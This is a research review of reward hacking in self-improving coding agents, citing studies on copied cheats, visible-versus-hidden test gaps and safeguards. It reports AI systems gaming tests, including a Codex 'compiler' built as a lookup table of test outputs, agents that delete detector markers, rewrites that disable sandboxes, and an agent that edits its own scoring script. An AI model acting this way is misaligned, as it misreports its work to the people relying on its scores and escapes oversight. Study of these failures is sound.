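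In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule began as random choice, and the newest agent's version picked the next parents. The agents soon adopted standard search methods that balance high scores against little-explored options. These methods reached an average test score of 0.49, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the designers' own rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. This arrangement would allow an agent to favour its own descendants and so spread without earning a high score, though Zhang and colleagues do not describe any agent doing so.

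The team ran the experiments in sandboxes with time limits and no general internet access, and withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They acknowledge that hidden tests do not stop agents from gaming the scores used during the run. They warn that such systems could change faster than people can audit them, and argue that safety will increasingly depend on the quality of the evaluation. They recommend varied and regularly refreshed tests, along with human oversight. Their paper discusses gaming as a risk but does not measure it. The team published its logs, which made the outside audit possible.

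### Bad lessons in memory

Several HyperAgents runs produced agents that kept notes for their successors. In one note, an agent recorded that generation 66 had started accepting 94 per cent of papers, attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous generation and proposed stricter criteria. This advice is useful, but such notes can also pass bad lessons to later generations.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how an agent's safety changes as it learns from experience. One agent they tested, SE-Agent, writes code, summarises strategies from past attempts and reuses them. Without memory, it refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4 per cent. Nobody had attacked the agent or retrained its language model. When the team told it to treat its memories as reference material and make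 its own decisions, refusals recovered only to 66.9 per cent.

The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved safely until about round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. Shao and colleagues call this reward hacking during deployment. A single event had lasting effects, so the case does not fit well into a sharp division between isolated and compounding exploits.

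AFlow had a similar problem even without a memory of this kind. Shao and colleagues used it to optimise a workflow on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The resulting workflow generates three answers and combines or chooses among them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, in part because the final step tended to prefer more detailed answers, including harmful ones. AFlow had the lowest rate of tampering in Wang and colleagues' audit, which flagged nothing in some of its final HumanEval workflows. Optimisation can evidently remove a property that designers value without any tampering that an auditor would notice.

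These results concern safety more than exploits, but they show how a trait nobody scores can drift while a loop optimizes for something else. The drift can also be favourable. In a system built by Srikanth and colleagues, the agents became less prone to reward hacking over successive generations.

### Cheating that spreads through shared records

Two studies from autumn 2026 examined whether one agent's exploit makes other agents more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most used GPT 5.6 Luna, which was also the auditor in the tampering study.

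Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited special treatment for test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the expected wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' code, usually with each submission marked "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check accepted any submission that passed the visible tests.

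Seven per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

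A single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. It raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna and from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

Vaid considers two explanations, that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the file simply supplies a method that works. There is evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the rejected code cheated anyway.

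The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share of cheaters to 12 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

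Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small language models on programming tasks with a leaky evaluator. One model learned to add a settings file that made failed tests appear to pass, and another learned to end the test program early with a success code. The team then showed other models several of these agents' passing submissions from different tasks and measured how often those models cheated. They counted a submission as a cheat only if it contained a known trick, passed the leaky evaluator and failed a strict one.

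This table gives the results for the settings-file trick:

| Model that saw the code | After 3 examples | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Low figures do not always indicate good behaviour. Some weaker models rarely copied the trick, perhaps because they could not make it work. GPT-5.5 is capable enough, but it cheated more under pressure. After seeing ten examples, it went on to cheat on about a quarter of the tasks where its first attempt had failed and the evaluator had shown it the errors.

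Cheating could also spread through a plan, without any code to copy. The model that had learned the settings-file trick wrote plans for other models to carry out, and could revise them after seeing the results. Llama-3.3-70B cheated on 40.9 per cent of tasks when it followed these plans, but never when the planner had not learned to cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine also separates planning from coding in a similar way.

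### When copied exploits grow or die out

Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing submissions. Only the first agent had been trained to cheat. Honest solutions generally displaced cheating ones across the full set of tasks, but cheating often persisted on hard tasks, where honest solutions were scarce. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it even increased, as the copied code gained comments that justified the trick more persuasively.

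Their mathematical model explains the difference. When cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of earlier submissions an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among them, and u is the chance that it solves the task honestly after seeing none. If a small share x of the submissions are cheats, an agent has about a kx chance of seeing one and a kxθ chance of producing another. Honest solutions appear at a rate of u, so the new share is roughly kxθ divided by u.

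Suppose each agent sees five submissions and has a 6 per cent chance of cheating after seeing one cheat. If agents solve 60 per cent of tasks honestly, R is 0.5 and the share of cheats halves at each step. If they solve only 20 per cent, R is 1.5 and the share grows by half. Cheating can therefore die out on easy tasks and take over on hard ones, even when agents are equally likely to copy it.

### From shared records to archives

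Neither study tested a self-improvement loop, but an archive resembles a shared record in some respects. The AI CUDA Engineer's prompts included earlier kernels that had passed its tests, much like the passing submissions that Hu and colleagues showed their models. The meta agent in HyperAgents can read the whole archive.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent inherits any exploit in its parent's harness because it receives the parent's code. One of Vaid's experiments bears on the separate question of whether a child would imitate an exploit in its parent's past work. When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the file presented it as a teammate's.

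The experiments are also a poor guide to archives because Vaid's problems could not be passed honestly, whereas most loops can find genuine improvements. Hu and colleagues found that when an agent combined several candidate solutions into one, cheats almost never survived if an honest candidate had also passed. An archive with plenty of honest, high-scoring entries should therefore have some protection against cheats.

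Selection could remove that protection. The formula for R assumes that agents see a random sample of passing submissions, but a self-improvement loop favours high scores, and an exploit may score far above any honest entry. In that case, R would probably underestimate the spread. Hu and colleagues saw a mild form of this selection effect when they had models assign tasks to four coding agents based on their past work. Several models gave more tasks to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because its record of passes looked better.

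The evidence is mixed on whether cheating persists. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier games. Some took several games to discover that they could look up the hidden answer, but a model that had looked it up once almost always did so again. Vaid found a weaker effect on new problems. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. An archive that stores working code may therefore preserve an exploit better than one that stores only advice, though Vaid says the long-term effect of accepted cheats in shared memory is still an open problem.

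Fixing an evaluator halfway through a run stops it from rewarding the same exploit again, but earlier exploits stay in the archive with their old scores until somebody retests them. Marking them as invalid may not stop them from spreading, since many of Vaid's agents copied code that was marked as rejected. Removing such code from the record might work better, but Vaid did not test that.

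## Whether stronger models, longer search and hidden scores reduce exploitation

Exploits can build up in an archive only if agents keep producing them. Builders might make exploits rarer by using a stronger model, by letting the search run long enough for legitimate solutions to outscore exploits, or by selecting on a score the agent cannot see. Most measurements of these remedies come from three papers that one company, Weco AI, published in 2026.

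Weco has a commercial interest in the subject. It offers engineers a research agent that optimises code and a dashboard for monitoring such experiments, and it raised $8 million in seed funding in 2025, according to AI Engineer, an industry events organiser. Both of its founders co-wrote all three papers. Two of the papers are unflattering to coding agents in general, while the third reports that a Weco system produced agents that hack less.

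### The gap between visible and hidden tests

The second of the papers, *SpecBench*, measures how far a visible score overstates what an agent has built. It sets 30 programming tasks, from a small parser for data files to an operating system kernel whose reference solution runs to 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It writes code, runs these tests and revises. The Weco team then runs hidden tests that combine the same features, and calculates the "reward hacking gap":

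Δ = s(visible) − s(hidden)

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes.

One task is to build a database that runs queries in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. In SQL, JOIN combines two tables, GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value, and HAVING filters the resulting groups. One agent wrote a separate piece of code for each command and passed every visible test. Its program failed a hidden test that joined a table of employees to a table of departments, grouped the result by department and filtered the groups, because the grouping code could not find the columns that the join had brought in. The program passed 35 per cent of the hidden tests, 65 points below its score on the visible ones. This task has only 11 hidden tests, so each one moves the result by about nine points.

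The most blatant case came from a task to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" just looked up each test program in that table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search chose the lookup table because it ranked solutions only by their visible score.

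Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The Weco team fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, and found a rise of 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The paper's abstract gives 28 points and overstates the finding by describing it as growth in the gap generally. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. There were about 2,000 runs but only 30 tasks, and the long ones, such as compilers and a JavaScript engine, differ from a small parser in more than length.

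### Gaming or incompetence

An agent that tried honestly but could not pass the harder tests would also produce a gap. The Weco team classified the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, features worked separately but not together, or the program missed unusual cases. The team writes that the SQL agent was not deliberately hacking.

The paper defends the measure on the grounds that the hidden tests add no requirement missing from the specification, so a program that meets the specification should pass both sets. This is a good reason to think the visible score was too high, but it doesn't show whether an agent took a shortcut or couldn't do the work.

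One of the team's experiments partly separates a lack of ability from a lack of incentive. They added visible tests that combined features, so agents could no longer do well by treating each feature separately. On the SQL task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that agents could do the work but had lacked a reason to. But on the compiler task the gap rose by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. The team concludes that some combinations were hard to build.

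The Weco team also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision for a different project. Nobody had optimised it on SpecBench, so it could not have gamed the visible tests. It passed 97.8 per cent of them but only 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler failed to reject, because the tests used in its development contained only valid programs. The team calls this reward hacking, but human developers with the same tests could easily have made the same omission, so a gap of this size can apparently arise without any attempt to game a score.

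A small gap isn't necessarily a good result either, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Some agents on the compiler task got a gap of zero this way.

The gap between visible and hidden scores is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents cheat, but a useful measure of how much the visible score overstates a program's quality. Whatever its cause, this overstatement matters in a self-improvement loop, because selecting on the visible score means selecting a program that only looks finished over a better one with a lower score.

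### Stronger models

In *SpecBench*, almost every model scored close to full marks on the visible tests. Models that did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. But even the strongest models had some gap, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an average gap of between 43 and 48 points.

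If most of the gap comes from incompetence, this result is almost self-evident, since better programmers write programs that pass more tests. It is weaker evidence that stronger models are less willing to exploit a score.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) comes nearer to measuring willingness because it gives agents programming problems in a setting where they can tamper with the tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones hacked less. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 did not fit this pattern and hacked at a higher rate on ambiguous problems, where every model hacked far more often. Gabor and colleagues cannot rule out that hacking has only moved to harder tasks. A stronger model can solve more problems without cheating, so its hacking rate on a benchmark of fixed difficulty could fall even if it would cheat just as readily when stuck.

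Weco's earliest paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), shows that the ranking of models can depend on the task. Despite the title, the agents improved other programs rather than their own code. They worked on 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench and 10 algorithm problems from ALE-Bench, and the team counted a run as reward hacking if its public score improved but its private score did not.

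| Model | KernelBench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 55.7% |

Claude had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on algorithms, and GPT-5.1-Codex was the reverse. The ALE-Bench figures are imprecise because they come from only ten problems, but the table doesn't support ranking the three models by a general tendency to hack.

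These were leading models in late 2025, and much stronger ones have since been released. Some newer models resist cheating. In the experiments on copied cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a planted cheat. But the OpenAI agents that tampered with a benchmark's scorer in July 2026 were also far more capable than the models in these tables. Greater capability appears to remove exploits that occur because a model can't do the task, but not to reliably remove other exploits.

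### Longer search

A long search gives an agent time to replace a brittle solution with a sound one, but also more chances to find an exploit, as it did for the agents playing Wordle in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*.

The earliest Weco study ran each search for 100 steps. On KernelBench, the public score was a kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used it. The share of tasks with a public gain exceeded the share with a private gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps use up most of the legitimate improvements, and that later steps increasingly find ways to raise only the public score. Their examples include turning off the calculations that a network needs in order to learn, and writing a kernel that works only for a narrow range of input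 sizes.

The study's overall hacking rates, 73.8 per cent on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench, include some honest solutions that fell short. If a kernel doubles the speed of an operation that takes up 1 per cent of training time, training as a whole becomes only about 0.5 per cent faster, which random variation in the timing could easily hide. The study would count this useful kernel as reward hacking if the measured training speed did not rise.

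Luck could also explain part of the growth over time, because any public speedup above 1.0 counted as a gain, and the best of 100 noisy timings will probably exceed 1.0. On ALE-Bench, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full set, so hacking there meant overfitting to the limited set. Such overfitting is a problem for anyone relying on the public score, but an agent can overfit without using any trick.

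*SpecBench* uses a different measure and also finds that longer search does not solve the problem. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and it often grew in the worst tenth of runs. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that grew in later steps, probably because the agents kept adding fixes for individual visible tests without repairing the underlying design.

No search rule was best for every agent. Codex had its largest gap under a rule that always keeps the program with the best visible score so far. OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest gap under a rule that explores several branches, though that rule gave Codex its best hidden scores. Claude Code's gap was much the same under all the rules. Every rule either chose among programs by their visible scores or kept revising the latest one, so none could separate sound programs from those that only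 passed the visible tests.

### Asking the agent to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that leaves the score alone. In what they call retrospection, the search pauses and shows the model its history, including the code changes and their scores. The model then judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it thinks so, the system adds that warning to later prompts. The team compared several rules for when to pause:

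| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing the work after 15 per cent of steps gave a 17-point improvement, but reviewing it slightly more or less often gave none. It is hard to see why such a small change in frequency would matter. The paper offers no mechanism, and the result may not repeat.

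Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because an exploit is most likely to have just appeared at that point. These reviews cut hacking by 19 points on KernelBench but raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. One possible reason is that a model can recognise some kernel exploits by reading the code, while overfitting to test cases may leave no visible sign there. That would explain why reviews didn't reduce hacking on ALE-Bench, but not why they increased it.

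Even when the model identifies an exploit during retrospection, the search still selects candidates by their public score, so the exploit can remain the highest-scoring candidate and the starting point for further work.

### Selecting on a score the agent cannot see

AIDE², the system of two nested loops that Srikanth and colleagues described in September 2026, changes what the loop selects on. Its inner agent sees a public score for each attempt at a task. When its budget runs out, it hands in one solution per task. The system then scores those solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade for the agent:

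g(a) = (1/T) × [ r₁(x₁) + r₂(x₂) + … + r_T(x_T) ]

where a is the inner agent, T is the number of tasks, x₁ is the solution it hands in for the first task and r₁ is the private score for that task. The outer loop keeps whichever agent has the highest grade so far, and the outer agent starts from that one to produce the next version.

AIDE² grades each version by its average private score. Suppose one version gets public scores of 0.9 on both of two tasks but private scores of 0.5 and 0.6, for a grade of 0.55. Another gets public scores of 0.8 and 0.7 and private scores of 0.7 and 0.6, for a grade of 0.65. AIDE² would keep the second version, whereas a loop that used public scores would keep the first. Each version has the same fixed dollar budget for each task, so none can raise its grade by spending more.

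The main run lasted eight days and covered the original agent and 99 proposed rewrites. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, and the agents being rewritten ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The loop accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent, a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

The rejected rewrites are the most direct evidence that the hidden score mattered. Over three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score. Selecting on public scores would have favored them. They were not necessarily exploits, since some may have had a lucky public score or an unlucky hidden one. Srikanth and colleagues warn that the hidden score is noisy too, and that a single lucky result can misdirect the rest of the search.

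The private grade is also only partly hidden, because the outer agent reads the grades of all earlier versions before it proposes the next one. Over 99 attempts, the loop could therefore overfit to the private data. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent beat the original on all of them and matched or beat the human-built agent. On ALE-Bench, for example, the original scored 1,536, the human-built agent 1,511 and the final agent 1,790. On a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the selection set, the final agent improved on the starting code by about three times as much as the original agent did. Most of the gain in research ability therefore seems to be real.

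Showing a hidden score to the agent trying to raise it would be riskier. If an agent is told how many of its 100 answers on a test are right, it can change one, resubmit, and learn from the new total whether the change was correct. With enough submissions, it can work out the whole answer key. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes trouble with such an arrangement at Anthropic, where agents could not see the correct labels but did receive scores. Unlimited submissions made reward hacking worse, and practical caps on the number of submissions did not stop it. AIDE² avoids this particular leak by giving the inner agents only public scores.

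### Reward hacking on unseen kernels

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether their agents had become more or less likely to hack, using KernelBench, which had not been part of the selection. Each agent had 20 steps to make a kernel run faster in isolation. The team then used the kernel in training one of three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there.

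There were 38 combinations of a kernel and a network. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Agent | Cases of reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 21 of 38 | 55% |
| Version 47 | 15 of 38 | 39% |
| Version 85, the final agent | 12 of 38 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 15 of 38 | 39% |

The final agent hacked in nine fewer cases than the original. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop would run from about 2 to 45 percentage points. So the final agent probably hacks less than the original on these tasks, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The final agent hacked in only three fewer cases than the human-built one, which could easily be chance. The difference between versions 47 and 85 could easily be chance too.

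The calculation is rough. All the agents faced the same 38 combinations, so a case-by-case comparison could be more precise. But if some kernels appear in more than one network, the 38 combinations provide less information than 38 independent ones would.

The figures have changed since Weco's first announcement in July. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's account of that announcement, gives rates of 63 per cent for the original agent, 34 per cent for the final one and 42 per cent for the human-built one, which would be 24, 13 and 16 cases out of 38. The pattern is the same, but the original agent's count differs by three cases, as much as the final agent's lead over the human-built agent in September.

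The test covered only one lineage. Two other runs of the same system accepted two and four rewrites, and the result would be much more convincing if their lineages showed a similar decline. The test also gave agents only 20 steps. In Weco's earlier study, public and private gains diverged between steps 10 and 100, so the final agent might hack more if it had more steps.

### What might have caused the decline

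Srikanth and colleagues say they cannot tell from their measurements which rewrites reduced the hacking. An obvious candidate is a sentence the final agent adds to every coding prompt, reminding the model that a hidden test will score its solution and that it should prefer robust approaches. The agent also asks the model to try again if its code is nearly empty, which would catch some of the crudest exploits.

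Another of the agent's safeguards is an evolved rule that penalises candidates whose scores are far from those of the other top candidates, to avoid choosing lucky results. It can't have helped, because when the team replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed which candidate the agent chose. Noqta nevertheless lists it as part of a "three-layer defense" against reward hacking.

Other changes could have reduced hacking unintentionally. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring candidate, so if an exploit scored highest, every later candidate would have been built on it. The final agent divides its effort among several strategies, including one that aims for robust and simple solutions. It also gives the model a short summary of recent attempts instead of the full history, which leaves fewer old exploits to copy.

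Researchers could test these explanations by removing the reminder from the final agent, or adding it to the original one, to see how much of the decline that single instruction could produce. If it accounts for most of the decline, builders could get most of the benefit without an eight-day search.

Weco did not report a matching run that selected on public scores, so nobody knows whether the hacking rate would have declined without the hidden score. Noqta writes that the pressure against hacking came "purely" from the split between public and private scores. This is plausible, because an agent that exploits the public score will submit solutions with poor private scores, which the loop will tend to reject. The decline is compatible with hidden scores reducing exploitation, and it is evidence against the view that selection on any score must make agents hack more.

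### The repaired scoring script

The final agent also changed how one task was scored. That task's private scoring script had a bug that made it crash on every test case if a single case failed. Without being asked, AIDE² added a patch that stopped one failure from affecting the other cases, describing it as "a narrow, low-risk intervention targeting a verified failure mode". Srikanth and colleagues say that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

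The edit was benign, but the agent had nothing to gain by leaving the bug alone, since the bug could only lower its grade. For example, if a solution passed 49 of 50 test cases, the broken script would give it no credit, while the repaired one would give it credit for 49. Repairing the script therefore made the grade both higher and more accurate. The episode doesn't show what the agent would do if an accurate score were lower than a false one.

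The patch also makes the grades harder to compare, because a version that has it can earn points on that task for work that would have earned an earlier version nothing. This could account for some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778, but the four outside benchmarks show that it cannot explain all of the improvement.

More importantly, the patch shows that hiding the private data from the inner agent did not fully protect the private score, because the agent's code could still affect how a script scored that data. A slightly different patch could have recorded each failed test case as a pass. It would have needed the same access as the repair, and the outer loop, which compares agents only by their grades, would have ranked the resulting agent higher.

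## Whether exploits can be foreseen or ruled out

Builders have described many of these exploits as surprises. They may have expected no exploit, expected a different kind, or foreseen the kind but not the exact edit. Precedents since the early 1980s suggest that builders can expect exploits and list the likely kinds, but can rarely predict the exact edit.

### A rule that took credit for discoveries

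In 1976, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work on Eurisko, a program meant to make discoveries. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often succeeded, try to generalise it", and could apply them to one another to produce new ones. Each heuristic had a "worth" of up to 1,000, based on how useful it had been, and a record of its creator. According to the journalist George Johnson, these records all named Lenat at first, but more and more named the heuristic that had produced the new concept.

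One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote soon reached a worth of 999. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recalls the excitement and the difficulty of seeing what was so good about it. The heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture.

Lenat found this sort of trick hard to prevent because heuristics could edit all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code on a "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not change. Four decades later, the Darwin Gödel Machine protected its archive in a similar way but left the code that wrote the logs open to editing.

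Lenat also used Eurisko to design a fleet for a wargame tournament with about 200 pages of rules. A hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 but carried 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 huge ships would be best, but Eurisko's fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a very different Eurisko fleet won in 1982.

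Lenat wanted to win, so these loopholes were not exploits in the sense of gaining a score against the designer's wishes. But the method that found them was the same. He did not think the loopholes were an accident, because any 100-page model of the real world, he wrote, is bound to be incomplete and "have rough edges".

### Exploits without a language model

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. Several are about GenProg, a tool that repairs a faulty program by making many altered copies and breeding new ones from those that pass the most tests.

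In one evaluation, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, so the evaluator had nothing to compare and gave perfect scores to that candidate and to others in the population. When researchers limited each program's processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

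These cases involve a weak test, a damaged measurement and an evaded limit. GenProg had no language model, so it could not have misread an instruction or resented a restriction. Random variation and a score were enough to produce its exploits. An exploit alone is therefore poor evidence of a plan, though this doesn't settle what happened inside the later systems.

The collection cannot show how common exploits are, because its organisers picked the most striking of 90 submissions. But they write that the field's most common surprise is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. One organiser, Jeff Clune, later co-wrote the papers on the AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine, so those teams had good reason to expect exploits of some sort.

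### How often a model switches off a safeguard

A closer precedent appeared ten months before the AI Scientist. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) began with a short program, called an improver, that prompts a language model for better versions of some code, scores them and returns the best. The team then ran the improver on its own code and scored each new improver by the average quality of the solutions it produced on other tasks.

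The improver had limits on how often it could call the language model and the scoring function. Most early programs kept to these limits even when the team did not strictly enforce them, but programs that ignored them scored better, so the improver selected those. The model also tended to drop the written limits when it revised the code, supposedly to simplify it. At least one proposal tried to set up new language model access with a larger allowance.

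Zelikman and colleagues tested how often a model would disable a safeguard. They added a sandbox setting, generated 10,000 independent rewrites of the original improver, and searched the text of each for signs that it would run code outside the sandbox. They then repeated the test with a warning not to change the setting.

| Model | Rewrites that bypassed the sandbox | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
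| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning did not help, and the slight increases could easily be due to chance. Where the model's output included a comment on the change, the stated reason was efficiency or something similar. Zelikman and colleagues found no mention of anything malicious, though they call a model's intent "ill-defined".

No selection took place among these rewrites, so the figures measure how often a model proposes such an edit before any score can favour it. Even a low rate matters in a long search. If each proposal independently had a 0.42 per cent chance of bypassing the sandbox, the chance of at least one bypass would be about 34 per cent in 100 proposals and over 98 per cent in 1,000. A builder could therefore be nearly certain that a long run would include such an edit, but could not tell in advance which proposal would contain it. Whether the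 edit then spread would depend on its score.

STOP also produced an accuracy of more than 1,000 per cent. The task was to predict a label, 0 or 1, for each string in a set, and the scoring code divided the number of correct predictions by the number of strings. Some programs returned their predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which the code accepted without reporting an error. Suppose there are 30 strings, and the wrong shape makes the code compare every prediction with every label. If half of the 900 comparisons match by luck, the accuracy is 450 divided by 30, or 1,500 per cent. An accuracy above 100 per cent is obviously wrong, but a similar fault that gave 95 per cent might have gone unnoticed.

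### From the kind of exploit to the exact edit

Each of the best-known Sakana AI cases has an earlier counterpart:

| Later case | Earlier case |
|---|---|
| The AI Scientist tried to extend a time limit | A STOP program tried to get a larger allowance of model calls |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed the markers a detector needed | A GenProg candidate deleted the files an evaluator needed |
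| An AI CUDA Engineer kernel passed without doing the calculation | A GenProg program passed a sorting test without sorting |

The match between the markers and the deleted files is especially close. In both cases, the checker found nothing and treated that as success.

Such matches are easy to find afterwards, however. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The category "tampering with the measurement" is also broad enough to fit many exploits nobody had imagined. A fairer test is whether someone who has already seen one exploit can predict the next.

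The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time, and wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication. His system measured each new mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. The system therefore measured them as slow and did not delete them.

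Ofria made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment. Replication rates still rose, because some organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then replicate faster outside it. Ofria already knew that organisms could pass the test by behaving differently in it, but that had not been enough to foresee this new method. He finally stopped the increase by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

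The exact route is even harder to predict. In another experiment with digital organisms, the function researchers were waiting for, which checks whether two numbers are equal, evolved in about half of the populations. It worked differently each time and took anywhere from 17 to 43 instructions. Someone who had run the experiment before could forecast how often the function would appear, but not what its code would look like. This function was a legitimate solution, but the same could hold for exploits.

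Even an exact forecast does not guarantee prevention, since Sakana AI's team knew about the memory exploit before it released kernels that used it.

### Whether open-ended search is harder to predict

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended search poses a special control problem. In ordinary optimisation, designers score the result they want, even if badly, but in open-ended search they often set up conditions that they hope will produce it. Their role is then more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

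Biological evolution shows how far results can be from the incentive that produced them. It favoured survival and reproduction, and one result was human intelligence. Humans then developed desires that only roughly track reproduction, and invented birth control. Anyone who knew only the original incentive would have had trouble predicting either step.

A chance event early in a search can also change which later steps are possible. Where candidates interact, a change in one can alter what succeeds for the rest. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that suited an early stage may stop working later.

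Ecoffet and colleagues leave open the possibility of prediction, since open-ended systems may have higher-level regularities even when their details are unpredictable. The evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest caused widespread damage without affecting the pest.

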